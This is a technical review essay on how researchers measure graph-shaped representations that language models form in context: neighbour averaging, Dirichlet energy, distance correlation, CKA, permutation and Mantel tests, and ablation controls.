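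The timing is also hard to explain by averaging. Previous-token heads work from the start of the text, and a 200-token walk on the 4×4 grid contains each ordered pair of neighbours about four times. A single round of averaging should therefore be nearly complete by then, but the grid in the plots keeps getting clearer up to 1,400 tokens. The slow convergence that Yang and colleagues describe may explain the delay better.

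The shape of the grid could help to distinguish one round of averaging from many. We again measure each word's distance from the vertical centre line, scaled so that the inner words are at 1. After one round, the corners are at 1.59 and the side words in the middle rows are at 1.98. After repeated averaging with equal weights, they are at 2.00 and 2.23, so a single round pulls the corners inward much more.

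### Byproduct or mechanism

Arditi concludes that the geometry is a byproduct of how the model solves the task, although the wording in the conference abstract is only "may be a byproduct". Testing whether the model uses the geometry requires removing it while leaving the heads in place. The blogger jackransome did this in a replication published in March 2026, the same month as Arditi's post.

To find where in the activations the grid lies, jackransome first took the plane of the first two principal components in each of ten runs and measured the distances between the planes, on a scale where random planes average about 1.41. The planes were very similar when the same words were in the same places. They were barely aligned when the words were rearranged, which jackransome had not expected but which neighbour mixing would explain. In the toy model, each direction of the plane is a weighted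 sum of the sixteen word vectors, with weights that depend on where the words are on the grid. Moving the words at random should therefore give a distance of about 1.32, close to the average for random planes. Most processes that arrange a fixed set of word vectors into a grid would have a similar effect, so this result does not distinguish one round of averaging from the others.

Because the plane varied a little even when the words were in fixed places, jackransome combined the ten planes into a three-dimensional subspace that held 93.3 per cent of their variation. Removing this subspace from the activations reduced accuracy from 89.4 to 69.5 per cent, whereas accuracy was 89.7 per cent after removing three random dimensions.

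The next experiments removed both the subspace and previous-token heads, which jackransome calls copy heads. Removing the top two heads and the subspace together lowered accuracy more than removing either alone. Without the top 32 heads, accuracy was 28 per cent, and removing the subspace as well reduced it to 20 per cent, barely above the 18.8 per cent expected by chance. From these results, jackransome concludes that the heads account for most of the performance and that the geometry is a significant part of how they contribute.

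The experiments show that the model uses something in the subspace, but it may not be the grid. The subspace contains the directions in which the words differ most, so removing it also makes the words harder to tell apart. This would impair an induction circuit even if the circuit didn't use the grid, because it has to match the current word with earlier occurrences. Random dimensions are as weak a control here as the random vector Park and colleagues used when they moved words on the graph. In the toy model, the top two components account for 37 per cent of the variance between words, whereas three random dimensions out of 4,096 would account for less than 0.1 per cent.

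The same problem affects the result with 32 heads removed. If those heads build the grid, as Arditi's plots suggest, the second removal should have had little grid left to damage, yet accuracy still fell by eight points. Other heads might maintain a weaker grid, as jackransome suggests for the two-head experiment, or the subspace might still help to identify the words without the grid.

Other work from 2026 has not settled the question. Lepori and colleagues found that models make little use of these representations in other tasks, as we would expect if they were a byproduct. But Kowalyshyn and colleagues conclude that copying and a representation of the whole graph operate together, partly because transplanting activations from one text to another favoured neighbours that had never appeared next to the current word.

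## Two graphs over the same words

Kowalyshyn and colleagues base part of their conclusion on texts that follow two graphs at once. A set of words can have more than one plausible graph, and the same vectors can score well on one and badly on another. For example, language models already arrange the days of the week in a ring, and Park and colleagues tested what happens when a text defines a different ring over the same seven words.

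### Seven weekdays in a new order

Park and colleagues arranged the days of the week in shuffled order on a new ring and gave Llama-3.1-8B random pairs of neighbours from it. In their illustration, the new ring joins only days that are not next to each other in the calendar. The model first predicts calendar neighbours. The probability it assigns to them soon drops, then declines slowly as the model switches to the new neighbours.

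The activations keep more of the old order than the predictions do. At layer 21, the first two principal components still show the calendar ring, and the edges of the new ring form a star across it. The new ring appears in the third and fourth components. Park and colleagues split the energy on the new ring by component and found that it falls as the context grows in components 3 and 4 but not in 1 and 2. They conclude that the new structure is present but does not dominate the old one.

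### The calendar circle scored on three rings

Suppose the seven day vectors form a perfect circle in calendar order, with adjacent days 51.4° apart. This is roughly true in Llama-3.1-8B, where Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim (2026), in *Spokes, not a Ring*, measured angles of 44° to 60° between adjacent days. Joining each day to the day s places later gives a ring for s = 1, 2 or 3, and the circle's energy per unit variance on that ring is 2 − 2cos(2πs/7).

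| Ring | Energy per unit variance | Divided by the shuffled mean |
|---|---|---|
| Calendar order | 0.75 | 0.32 |
| Days two apart | 2.45 | 1.05 |
| Days three apart | 3.80 | 1.63 |
| Mean over shuffled labels | 2.33 | 1 |

The same seven vectors have energy far below chance on one ring and far above chance on another, although all three rings have seven edges and the same eigenvalues. Together, the rings contain each of the 21 pairs of days once, so their energies add up to 7 for any set of vectors. If the energy on the calendar ring is below chance, the average energy on the other two must therefore be above chance.

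This can hide a new ring completely. Suppose the calendar circle has 70 per cent of the variance, and a perfect circle for the new ring, which links days three apart, has the other 30 per cent. The energy on the new ring is then 0.7 × 3.80 + 0.3 × 0.75 = 2.89, well above the shuffled mean, even though components 3 and 4 represent that ring perfectly. The new circle would need 48 per cent of the variance to bring the energy down to the shuffled mean. Splitting the energy by component, as Park and colleagues did, is therefore a sensible way to handle a strong prior structure.

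### What to expect in components 3 and 4

The split needs its own baseline because seven words leave few components in which a second ring could appear. Once we subtract the mean, only six independent patterns remain, two each for waves with one, two and three cycles around the calendar. The one-cycle waves form the calendar ring, the two-cycle waves form a ring linking days three apart, and the three-cycle waves form a ring linking days two apart. If the calendar ring fills components 1 and 2, the other rings can appear only in the remaining four.

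Components 3 and 4 then have an average overlap of 0.5 with the new ring's layout even if the remaining variation is random, compared with 0.33 for a random plane in all six dimensions. Checking both components 3–4 and components 5–6 and keeping the better match would raise the average to 0.625. An overlap above 0.9 in components 3 and 4 would still occur by chance only about one time in a hundred. The clear ring in the plot is therefore unlikely to be an accident, but Park and colleagues do not report its overlap.

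Removing the calendar circle also lowers the energy baseline. On the ring of days three apart, the average energy per unit variance of a random plane falls from 2.33 to 1.60 in the remaining four dimensions, without any new structure.

Neighbour averaging would produce the same division between components. Because the text consists of separate pairs, a neighbour on the new ring precedes each word about half the time. If the new ring joins days three apart and the copied vector is as strong as the word's own, averaging multiplies the new ring's slow waves by 1.31 and the calendar's waves by 0.55. The calendar ring stays in the first two components as long as it starts with at least 5.7 times as much variance as the new ring's layout. The new ring moves into components 3 and 4, where energy per unit variance falls from about 1.60 to 0.75, while in components 1 and 2 it stays at 3.80. The weekday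 result therefore doesn't show that the model minimises energy in a part of its activations reserved for the task.

A structure's position among the components also depends on what else varies in the data. Gupta and colleagues used sentences that combined seven days with 22 clock times and analysed the activations at the weekday without averaging them by day. The first component mostly followed the clock time, and the weekday ring was in components 2 and 3. The ring ranked lower because the prompts contained a larger source of variation, not because it had meaningfully weakened.

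The results also depend on where in the prompt researchers read the activations. David and Fomin (2026), in *Context Is King*, stated a new order of the days as a rule instead of giving example pairs. They scored each order by the rank correlation between the dissimilarities of the day vectors and the number of steps around the ring. At the last token of the prompt, Gemma-31B scored 0.87 on the new order and −0.03 on the calendar, averaged over ten random orders. Two random rings have an average correlation of zero, so −0.03 is about the value expected if no calendar structure remained. But at the weekday, earlier in the same prompt, the activations still followed the calendar.

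Model size also changes the result. Llama-3.1-8B scored only 0.08 on the new order in David and Fomin's test, and Qwen-9B kept the calendar ring. Park and colleagues therefore saw the calendar persist in one model, with one way of presenting the order and at one place in the text. Their result does not show that structure learned in training always dominates.

### A grid and a ring in one text

Kowalyshyn and colleagues avoided a strong prior by using words with no natural order. They mixed walks on a grid with walks on a ring over the same words, in varying proportions, and plotted the mean activations of Llama-3.1-8B. At intermediate proportions, they found both the grid and the ring, in separate principal components. They argue that copying would have blended the two graphs into one, so the separation suggests that the model represents each graph as a whole.

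The reported energy scores do not show the improvement seen in the plots. As the ring became visible, the degree-normalised energy on the ring went from 0.785 to 0.828 ± 0.076, where the second value comes from text that follows only the ring. The increase of 0.043 is smaller than the stated uncertainty, so it is not good evidence that the energy rose.

On this scale, a 16-word ring has a shuffled mean of 1.07 (chance) and a minimum of 0.076 (a perfect ring). The minimum equals the uncertainty by coincidence. Both measured values are only about a quarter of the way from chance to a perfect ring.

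The plot can show a perfect ring despite such a modest score, because unrelated variance dilutes the ring's effect on the energy, as it does on the grid. We would expect 0.828 if 24 per cent of the variance formed a perfect ring and the rest were unrelated to it. The other 76 per cent would contribute almost all of the energy, but it may be spread over so many components that the ring still fills the first two. The plot shows only the two components with the most variance, while the energy depends on all of them. The energy can therefore stay the same, or rise a little, as a ring moves from later components into the first two.

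### Neighbour averaging over two rings

The separate pictures are weaker evidence than they seem. Principal components are perpendicular by construction. The low eigenvectors of two unrelated graphs are also nearly perpendicular, since two random planes of patterns over sixteen words have an average overlap of only 0.13. The useful control is to average random vectors with their neighbours in the mixed walk and check whether the two graphs separate.

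We can do this exactly with two rings. Number sixteen words from 0 to 15. Ring A joins each word to the words one place away, and ring B joins it to the words three places away. Both are complete rings of sixteen words and they have no edges in common. If half the steps follow each ring, a word's predecessors are an equal mixture of its neighbours on A and B. One round of averaging then multiplies the wave with k cycles around ring A by

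1 + ½cos(2πk/16) + ½cos(6πk/16).

| Cycles around ring A | Cycles around ring B | Multiplier | Share of variance afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 1.65 | 34.2% |
| 5 | 1 | 1.27 | 20.2% |
| 2 | 6 | 1.00 | 12.5% |
| 4 | 4 | 1.00 | 12.5% |
| 6 | 2 | 1.00 | 12.5% |
| 3 | 7 | 0.73 | 6.7% |
| 7 | 5 | 0.35 | 1.5% |
| 8 | 8 | 0 | 0 |

The first two principal components show ring A and the next two show ring B, with small errors due to the random vectors. Each word's vector combines only its own random vector with those of its neighbours on both rings, and nothing in the calculation represents either ring as a whole. Principal component analysis separates this mixture into the two rings.

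The proportions matter, as Kowalyshyn and colleagues observed. Both rings appear in the first four components only when ring A supplies between about 17 and 60 per cent of the steps. Outside that range, a faster wave of the more common ring takes the place of the rarer ring. The two rings swap places when ring A supplies 29 per cent. A grid and a ring do not share all their eigenvectors, so their separation would be less exact and would depend on how the words were placed. Repeating the calculation with the real graphs would predict where each graph should appear at every proportion, which could be compared with the measured overlaps.

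The example also reproduces the puzzling energies. With equal proportions, the degree-normalised energy is 0.75 on both rings, but a plot of the first two components shows only ring A. Although ring B doesn't appear in the plot, it has a lower energy than the clearly visible ring in Kowalyshyn and colleagues' experiment.

### Transplanting activations between texts

Kowalyshyn and colleagues also gathered evidence by changing the activations. They made 200 pairs of 1,400-token texts in which one text followed the grid, the other followed the ring, and both ended on the same word. They then replaced the activation at the end of one text with the activation from the other and measured how far the model's preference between the two graphs moved, where 0 means no change and 1 means the preference transferred completely.

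| Layer | Preference transferred | Score for neighbours unseen in the receiving text |
|---|---|---|
| 16 | 0.60 | −2.81 |
| 26 | 0.86 | 0.49 |
| 30 | 0.99 | 2.00 |

The almost complete transfer at layer 30 is not surprising, because the model predicts the next word from the activation at the last position and few layers remain to change it. Replacing that activation is close to replacing the prediction. The 60 per cent transfer at layer 16 is more informative, because it shows that information about the graph has reached the final word by halfway through the model.

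The last column covers neighbours that never appear next to the final word in the receiving text. The positive scores in the late layers show that the transplant favours these neighbours, an effect that copying from the receiving text could not produce. But the transplanted activation comes from the donor text, where those edges did appear. A walk of 1,400 tokens would cross each edge in each direction about 44 times on a 16-word ring and about 29 times on a 4×4 grid. An induction circuit could therefore have found the neighbours in the donor text before the transplant. A stronger test would remove some edges from both texts.

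Kowalyshyn and colleagues also calculated the average difference between grid and ring activations from 1,000 texts of each kind, and added it to the activations in 500 new pairs. At a strength of 5, averaged over layers 20 to 28, this moved the preference 45 per cent of the way from the ring to the grid. A random vector of the same length moved it 2 per cent, and a vector calculated with the grid and ring labels shuffled moved it about −1 per cent. The effect therefore depends on the vector's direction, not just its length.

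At a strength of 1, the effect was only 9 per cent, and steering in the reverse direction was weaker. The single vector was also poor at changing the scores of particular unseen neighbours. It might contain general information about the kind of text the model is processing, while other parts of the activation determine each word's neighbours.

The interventions show that late activations contain usable information about which graph the text follows, but not that the model can infer an edge that neither text contained. Neighbour averaging can explain the separate pictures. The evidence is therefore not enough to conclude that the model represents the whole graph in addition to copying.

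### Choosing rivals for the graph

A score is easier to interpret when the researcher chooses both the graph and some alternative graphs before looking at the activations. The best alternative has the same shape as the original but assigns the words to different nodes, because the two graphs then have the same number of edges, the same baseline and the same minimum.

The two competing graphs should also share as few edges as possible. A randomly shuffled ring of weekdays shares 2.33 edges with the calendar ring on average, so representations arranged in a calendar circle would also lower the energy on the shuffled ring. Only 23 of the 360 possible rings through seven words share no edges with the calendar ring.

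With so few words, a researcher can score every ring. David and Fomin tried all 5,040 orderings of the days and found that the order stated in the prompt fitted best. Each ring appears 14 times among those orderings, because it can start at any of seven days and run in either direction. They therefore compared 360 different rings, so the smallest possible p-value is 1/360, or about 0.003.

Measuring energy on a rival graph that the text never mentions can reveal a general change in the activations. In *文脈内構造切替下での大規模言語モデルにおける文脈内表現学習の幾何学的解析*, Horiba and Yakoh (2026) gave Llama-3.2-1B 3,000-token texts in which the graph changed after 1,000 tokens and changed back after 2,000. In one condition, both graphs used the same words but had no edges in common. After the first change, the model followed the new graph better and the old one much worse, yet the energy fell to similarly low values on both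 graphs.

Horiba and Yakoh take this as a sign that the model reorganises the words to suit both graphs. This is possible, since both rings in the averaging example are below chance. But they divide the energy by the numbers of edges and coordinates, not by the variance, so it would have the same effect if all the distances shrank. A third graph that shares no edges with the other two would distinguish these explanations. If its energy fell as much, the vectors would merely have moved closer together. The edge share would provide the same check.

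Sixteen words have 15 principal components, which form 105 pairs, so searching through the pairs needs the same correction as searching over k. For weekdays, the baseline should also keep the calendar ring fixed and randomise only the remaining variation. Otherwise, it would not account for the advantage a new ring has when the calendar occupies the first two components.

### Graphs taken from the model itself

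Choosing the graph from the activations makes the test circular. *Ten common statistical mistakes to watch out for* describes circular analysis, or "double dipping", as using the same data to define what to test and then to test it. For any seven vectors with no ties, one of the 360 rings has the lowest energy. A researcher who picked that ring and then shuffled the labels would get a p-value of 0.003 from pure noise.

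Choosing the ring with one set of texts and scoring it with another would fix this problem if the texts had independent noise. It would not reveal what produced the ring, since a stable side effect of copying would appear in both sets. Rubinov (2023), in *Circular and unified analysis in network neuroscience*, describes a related circularity in which researchers present a consequence of known facts as a new discovery, and estimates that it has affected more than 3,000 studies in a decade. Rubinov suggests building the known facts into a benchmark model and testing new claims against it. Neighbour averaging can serve as that benchmark for graph tracing.

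Some researchers take the graph from the model's attention instead. In *Geometry of Reason* (2026), the nodes are the tokens of a text, and the attention between two tokens determines the weight of their edge. The Dirichlet energy measures whether tokens with strong attention between them have similar activations. It is one of several scores the method uses to predict whether a piece of mathematical reasoning is valid.

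*A Graph Signal Processing Perspective on Numerical Sequence Representations* (Bao, Qi and colleagues, 2026) uses similar graphs to study how models process sequences of numbers. It pairs each layer's attention with the activations entering that layer, because the model computes the attention from those activations. This means the graph and the vectors are not independent. A low energy could partly reflect how the layer computes attention, so it would not be evidence that the model had learned a graph that exists in the data.

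This matters less when the aim is to compare inputs. Bao and colleagues found that simple periodic sequences produce smoother activations on the attention graph than chaotic ones as the context grows. As controls, they measured the activations using only token order, and the attention without the activations. Both showed the same broad trends but separated the types of sequence less clearly. The differences between inputs are therefore not an artefact of combining attention and activations in one score, but they also do not depend on the graph.

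Unlike the edges of a concept graph, attention has a direction, from the token that receives information to the token that supplies it. Bao and colleagues lose this information when they average the two directions to get an undirected graph. Dahlem, Maniloff and Misiura (2026) prove in *Self-Attention as Transport* that a score cannot identify the direction of information flow if swapping the two directions leaves it unchanged. They also compare real attention with random versions that keep its basic constraints. Shuffling the labels of a concept graph has a similar purpose, but an attention graph needs a more restrictive baseline because a token can attend only to itself and earlier tokens.

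## Distance correlation and representations the model does not use

Dirichlet energy uses only the pairs of words joined by an edge in the chosen graph, whereas distance correlation uses every pair, so it also tests whether words on opposite sides of the graph are far apart in the model. Distance correlation is a form of representational similarity analysis, which neuroscientists use to compare brains with computer models. A brain region and a model have no units in common, but researchers can measure the distance between each one's responses to any two stimuli. They test a model by comparing the table of distances it predicts with the table they measure in the brain (Nili, Wingfield and colleagues, 2014, *A Toolbox for Representational Similarity Analysis*).

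With a concept graph, the predicted table holds the distances between nodes. For sixteen words, it has 120 distances, and a second table holds the 120 distances between the words' mean activations. The score is the ordinary correlation between the two tables. *ReSi* (2024), a benchmark of similarity measures, uses the name "distance correlation" for a different statistic, published in 2007, which centres the rows and columns of both tables before comparing them.

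### Choosing a distance on the graph

The researcher has to choose how to measure distance on the graph. The usual choice is the number of steps on the shortest path, but distance in the spectral layout and commute time are also possible. The table shows how the choice changes the score on a 16-node ring.

| Arrangement of the words | Steps | Distance in the spectral layout | Commute time |
|---|---|---|---|
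| Circle, once around | 0.975 | 1 | 0.999 |
| Circle, twice around | −0.28 | −0.07 | −0.03 |
| Random vectors after one round of neighbour averaging | 0.68 | 0.78 | 0.81 |

The number of steps keeps growing up to the far side of the ring, whereas commute time levels off. Commute time rises from 30 to 56 between one step and two, but only from 126 to 128 between seven steps and eight. Neighbour averaging leaves all words three or more steps apart equally distant, so it scores higher when distances are compared with commute time than with steps. Steps are therefore the better choice for ruling out neighbour averaging.

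On a grid, the choice is often between Manhattan distance, which Lepori and colleagues use, and the straight-line distance between grid positions. Distances in a flat, evenly spaced 4×4 grid have a correlation of only 0.96 with Manhattan distance, because a diagonal is shorter than the route along the edges. A less grid-like arrangement has a correlation of 0.99. It gives each word six numbers, one for each of the three lines between columns and the three lines between rows. Each number is 1 if the word lies beyond that line and 0 if it does not, so the squared distance between two words equals their Manhattan distance. With straight-line distance, the flat grid has the higher correlation, 1 compared with 0.96 for the six-number code.

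Correlating ranks instead of distances removes part of the problem. A perfect circle then scores 1 against the number of steps, because its distances always increase with that number. The flat grid still scores below 1 against Manhattan distance, because some pairs four steps apart are closer together than some pairs three steps apart.

### Centred kernel alignment

Distance correlation is closely related to centred kernel alignment (CKA), a popular measure of similarity between neural networks. Williams (2025), in *An Equivalence Between Representational Similarity Analysis and Centered Kernel Alignment*, proves that the two methods give the same number under three conditions. The tables must hold squared distances, the researcher must subtract row and column averages from both, and the score must be the cosine between the tables. In terms of the Gram matrix K of the centred word vectors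 and a centred target matrix T for the graph,

CKA = tr(KT) / (‖K‖ ‖T‖).

The target can be spectral. With T = ZZᵀ, where Z holds the k low eigenvectors, the formula becomes

CKA = (share of variance captured by the low eigenvectors) × √(r/k),

where r = tr(K)²/‖K‖² is the effective number of dimensions in which the words vary. It is 2 if two directions share the variance equally and 15 if fifteen directions do.

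Suppose that a perfect layout of the 4×4 grid accounts for 30 per cent of the variance and the other thirteen directions share the rest equally. CKA is then 0.74, although the energy per unit variance is 2.70, not far below the chance level of 3.2. Unrelated variance lowers CKA less when it is spread over many directions, but the baseline is also higher. Shuffling the labels leaves r unchanged, so the mean CKA over shuffles is √(kr)/(n − 1), which is 0.33 in this example but 0.13 if the words vary equally in only two directions. This baseline depends on the vectors as well as the graph, unlike the baseline for subspace overlap.

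Another target is the pseudoinverse of L, which divides each non-constant eigenvector by its eigenvalue λ. CKA with this target therefore tests whether the variance along each of these eigenvectors is proportional to 1/λ, as in the representations that Hauri and colleagues derived. The distances corresponding to this target are proportional to the graph's commute times.

Williams also shows why centring matters. Without it, the cosine between two tables of squared distances can't fall below about a third for three points in a plane, even when CKA is 0. Ordinary correlation has no such lower limit because it subtracts the average distance.

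### Shuffling words instead of pairs

The 120 pairs in the correlation come from only sixteen words. Each word belongs to fifteen pairs, and the distances constrain one another. If "apple" is close to both "bird" and "car", then "bird" and "car" cannot be far apart. The standard p-value for a correlation assumes the pairs are independent, so it is much too small.

In the earlier example of a 4×4 grid with one vector for the left half and another for the right, the correlation with Manhattan distance is exactly 0.5. The correct p-value is about 0.0003, the same as for the energy. The textbook formula, which treats the 120 pairs as independent, would give a p-value below one in ten million.

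The Mantel test handles this correctly because it shuffles the words, as the permutation test for the energy does. Nathan Mantel introduced it in 1967 to detect clusters of cancer cases in space and time. *Letting the neural code speak* (2026), which compares tables of similarity between neurons in monkey visual cortex, explains that shuffling individual entries would destroy the table's structure and make the chance level too easy to exceed. *Alignment of visual brain encoding models with individual perceptual similarity judgments* (2026) uses the same kind of test on tables that compare eight people, because the 28 pairs are not independent.

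The Mantel test is known to give false positives when two unrelated quantities each vary smoothly across a map. Guillot and Rousset (2011), in *Dismantling the Mantel tests*, simulated such pairs and tested them at a nominal error rate of 5 per cent. The false-positive rate was 25 to 40 per cent with 50 sites and strong smoothness, and up to 55 per cent with 200 sites. With real elevations from 196 places in Cameroon and a simulated second quantity, it was 27.5 per cent.

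This happens because shuffling removes the smoothness of the shuffled quantity along with any link between the two. Two smooth patterns can easily line up by accident, since each amounts to only a few independent observations, but a smooth pattern and a scrambled one rarely do. The shuffled correlations therefore cluster too closely around zero. Ecologists often use a partial Mantel test, which first adjusts both tables for geographical distance, but Guillot and Rousset found that its errors were almost as frequent.

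The failure does not affect the basic test in graph tracing, because the experimenter places the words on the nodes at random and every shuffled placement could have occurred. But it would matter for concepts that already have their own order. Suppose a researcher joins cities with similar house prices, while a model's vectors for the cities vary smoothly across the map because of climate. The Mantel test could easily lead the researcher to conclude wrongly that the model represents house prices.

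For data on a regular grid, Guillot and Rousset suggest shifting all the values together, which preserves most of the smoothness. A 4×4 grid has only sixteen shifts, so the p-value could never fall below 0.06. On a ring, shifting leaves every graph distance unchanged, so it can't provide a test. Another option is to generate artificial data that are as smooth as the real data. *Testing Pairwise Association between Spatially Autocorrelated Variables* evaluates tests of this kind with 499 artificial pairs for each real pair. On a concept graph, averaging each node's random vector with those of its neighbours produces smooth artificial data.

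The text can also create spurious structure. A random walk visits neighbouring nodes at nearby positions, so if part of the activation drifts slowly through the text, neighbouring words will have similar activations. Shuffling the words afterwards would not reveal this drift, because the drift does follow the walk. In *Representational structure or task structure?*, Cai, Schuck and colleagues (2019) found a related bias in brain imaging, where the usual way of estimating responses adds structure to the similarity table that is not present in the brain activity.

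### The same scores with worse predictions

A network can have the information and still get a low score. Pashakhanloo and Zavatone-Veth (2026), in *Stimulus symmetries can confound representational similarity analyses*, consider four units that encode a direction on a circle, with preferred directions 90° apart. Each unit responds with the cosine of the angle between the stimulus and its preferred direction, or with 0 if the cosine is negative. A linear readout can recover the stimulus perfectly no matter how far the four preferred directions are rotated together.

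The distances do depend on the rotation. Suppose four test stimuli, also 90° apart, form a ring of four nodes. If the preferred directions coincide with the stimuli, all four responses are equally far apart and the edge share is 0.667, the chance level. If the units are rotated by 45°, the edge share is 0.5, the lowest possible value. More closely spaced stimuli would reduce the difference, because neighbours would be fairly close at any rotation.

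Lepori and colleagues studied the opposite case, in which the scores are good but the model may not use the structure. They tested four open-weight models trained to distinguish a user's message from their own reply. In one condition, they put the walk in the user's message, and the model had to begin its reply with a valid next word. In the other, they put the walk in the model's reply, so the model only had to continue it.

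For each model, graph and format, Lepori and colleagues used the context length, between 100 and 1,600, that gave the highest distance correlation in the late layers. They then tested 1,000 random placements of the words. The models reliably predicted a valid word when continuing the walk but struggled when the walk was in the user's message. Yet the edge share and distance correlation were about equal in the two formats, and any small difference favoured the user's message. Giving every model a context length of 1,500 did not help.

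The researchers call a representation inert if it is present in the activations but plays no causal role in the response. We would expect the same result if an induction circuit made the predictions, so the layout may never have been responsible for the good ones. When the model continues the walk, the last token is the current word, which an induction head can match with earlier occurrences. When the walk is in the user's message, formatting tokens follow the current word, so the model must first retrieve it.

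This is compatible with the experiments in which Park and colleagues moved words to new positions and Kowalyshyn and colleagues transplanted activations. Both groups changed the activation at the current word and measured the next prediction. A model could use a representation for that prediction but be unable to use it later in the text or for another task.

### Adaptive world modelling

To test whether the model could use the representation in another task, Lepori and colleagues followed the walk with examples of a rule, such as "move two steps down the grid". Each example gave a starting word and the word at the destination, and the model had to apply the rule to a new word. They call this task adaptive world modelling. They used one-step and two-step rules on all four graphs and added a rule on the 5×5 grid that moves two steps in one direction and one in the other. Most prompts had ten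 examples, but the two-step rule on the 4×4 grid had six because only eight pairs exist.

A model can partly solve a one-step rule by naming a random neighbour of the starting word. Lepori and colleagues calculate that this would be correct 53.3 per cent of the time on the 16-word line, 52.1 per cent on the 25-word line, 33.3 per cent on the 4×4 grid and 31.2 per cent on the 5×5 grid. The open models did poorly overall. One of their better results was about 40 per cent accuracy on the 4×4 grid, for both one-step and two-step rules.

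Even that figure is weak evidence that the models use the layout, because guessing by elimination is a stronger baseline. No two starting words share a destination, so a guesser can rule out every word that has already appeared as an answer. For the one-step rule on the 4×4 grid, choosing at random among the remaining neighbours would be correct about 59 per cent of the time, assuming the walk has revealed every edge. For the two-step rule, the six examples and the new starting word use up thirteen of the sixteen words. Guessing among the other three would be correct 33 per cent of the time without any knowledge of the grid.

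Lepori and colleagues then checked whether the rule itself was too difficult. When they listed each word with its coordinates, some models exceeded 75 per cent on the 4×4 grid, so difficulty in learning the rule from examples can't fully explain the failure. But the list also makes the task easier, because the model can look up coordinates in the text without forming any spatial representation.

They also compared the edge share of the words in the walk with that of the same words in the examples. They describe the result as energy in the walk divided by energy in the examples and take values above 1 to mean that the examples are worse, but that interpretation requires energy in the examples divided by energy in the walk. They conclude that the examples reflect the graph less faithfully than the walk does.

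There are two simpler reasons to expect that difference. First, a word appears only once or twice in the examples, so its average is noisier, and noise moves the edge share towards chance. Second, the token before each word in an example is part of the formatting, whereas in the walk it is always a neighbour or a separator that follows one. If the layout comes from copying the previous word, it should weaken as soon as the walk ends.

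### Later models and worked demonstrations

Lepori and colleagues also tested four closed models from 2025, Gemini 2.5 Flash, Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-5-mini and GPT-5, which could reason in text before answering. They did better than the open models on lines, but their accuracy collapsed on grids. Both Gemini models solved the task almost perfectly when the prompt stated the layout. The activations of closed models are not public, so nobody outside the companies can compute their Dirichlet energy or distance correlation.

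Newer models can do much better, at least when given worked demonstrations. *Few-Shot Demonstrations Elicit the Use of In-Context World Representations in LLMs*, published in September 2026, put complete demonstrations before the two-step task, each with its own walk, examples and answer, and a different placement of words on the nodes. With 32 demonstrations, GPT-6.1-Terra exceeded 80 per cent accuracy, even though its reasoning was switched off and it was told to answer without explanation. Lepori and colleagues had tried a similar prompt with three demonstrations, all with the same placement of words, and found little benefit.

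Some of the improvement comes from learning to eliminate words. When the researchers shuffled the final walk, which destroys the information about the graph, small Qwen3 models did almost as well as before. The closed models did clearly worse, so they were using the order of the walk. Models given demonstrations also chose the right word more often than chance among the three left after elimination.

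The geometry scores barely reflected any of this. In the walk, the edge share and the relative distances between words stayed almost the same from 0 to 32 demonstrations in three Qwen3 models and on five graphs. A linear probe trained to tell from two words' activations whether they are neighbours also worked equally well throughout. However, the direction of the structure in activation space changed. A probe trained without demonstrations identified neighbours poorly once there were demonstrations, and vice versa. The geometry scores do not depend on direction, so they could not detect this change, although it could greatly affect later layers that read from particular directions.

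The edge share did improve for the words in the examples, where the model has to apply the rule. A score measured there may therefore be better evidence of whether the model uses the representation than a score measured in the walk, although noise and formatting also affect it.

To test directly whether the models use the representation, the researchers removed the directions that the probe had found, then retrained the probe and removed more directions, repeating this for 20 rounds. As a control, they removed random directions and scaled each change to the same size. The scaling makes this a better control than the random dimensions that jackransome removed. The table shows how much the log-probability of the correct answer fell, averaged over the three Qwen3 models and five graphs.

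| Demonstrations | Graph directions removed | Random directions removed |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.085 | 0.176 |
| 16 | 0.083 | 0.062 |

The difference between the two columns moved in favour of the graph directions in all fifteen combinations of model and graph, and twelve of these changes were statistically significant. The researchers conclude that demonstrations make the model rely more on the graph. But on average, the difference changed because removing random directions became less harmful, not because removing the graph directions became more harmful. Demonstrations may have made the answers generally more robust to disturbances while the graph directions remained important, which would support the researchers' conclusion. As in the earlier experiments, however, a random control cannot show whether the model depends on the layout itself or on other information about the words.

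## Graphs memorised in a model's weights

A model can also learn a graph during training, from many tiny examples instead of one long prompt. In *Deep sequence models tend to memorize geometrically; it is unclear why*, Noroozizadeh, Nagarajan and colleagues (2026) trained networks on pairs of tokens, each pair representing two nodes joined by an edge. Each example contains only one node and one neighbour, so attention heads cannot average over hundreds of earlier words as they can in graph tracing. The shape of the graph still appeared in the networks' embeddings. An embedding is the vector a model stores for a token before any layer processes it, so each node has exactly one.

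### Two ways to store an edge

A network that has memorised a graph gives node v a high score as the next token after u whenever an edge joins them. Noroozizadeh and colleagues contrast two ways of computing that score from the embeddings φ(u) and φ(v). A lookup table, which they also call associative memory, uses a matrix between the embeddings:

score(u, v) = φ(u)ᵀ W φ(v), with W = Σ over edges φ(u)φ(v)ᵀ.

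The embeddings are random and nearly orthogonal, so each term of W affects the score of only one pair. The graph is stored entirely in W, so the embeddings' Dirichlet energy, subspace overlap and distance correlation would all be at chance, even though the network has learned every edge.

Geometric memory, in its simplest form, has no such matrix:

score(u, v) = φ(u) · φ(v).

When a model memorises a graph in its weights, the embeddings themselves must encode the graph. Neighbouring nodes must have similar embeddings, and since this applies to each node's neighbours in turn, the embeddings also relate nodes that never occur in the same example.

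It is unclear why training produces geometric memory when the same networks can use a lookup table, and the researchers leave the question open. When they froze random 512-dimensional embeddings and trained only the layer between them, the network memorised each of their small graphs within two steps of gradient descent, whereas a geometric arrangement took 100 to 200 steps to form. Geometric memory does not save much space either. On a ring, which has as many edges as nodes, the researchers estimate that a lookup table needs at most about twice as much storage.

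### Finding unseen paths

To test whether a network can use such an arrangement, Noroozizadeh and colleagues built path-star graphs, in which many separate paths of equal length lead away from one root. The network receives the last node of a path and must output the path from the root. The first step is the hardest because the root can have 10,000 branches. With a lookup table, the network would have to trace the path backwards one edge at a time without writing down the steps. If the embeddings on each path lie close together, the network only has to pick the neighbour of the root that best matches the last node.

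The researchers trained a 12-layer transformer on all the edges and on the first step of 75 per cent of the paths. It chose the first step correctly on up to 100 per cent of the other paths, in graphs of as many as 50,000 nodes. The embeddings of a path's first and last nodes were more similar to each other than to those on other paths, even in a network trained only on edges. Mamba, an architecture without attention, gave similar results. When the researchers instead put a small new path-star graph in each prompt, the transformer's accuracy stayed at chance.

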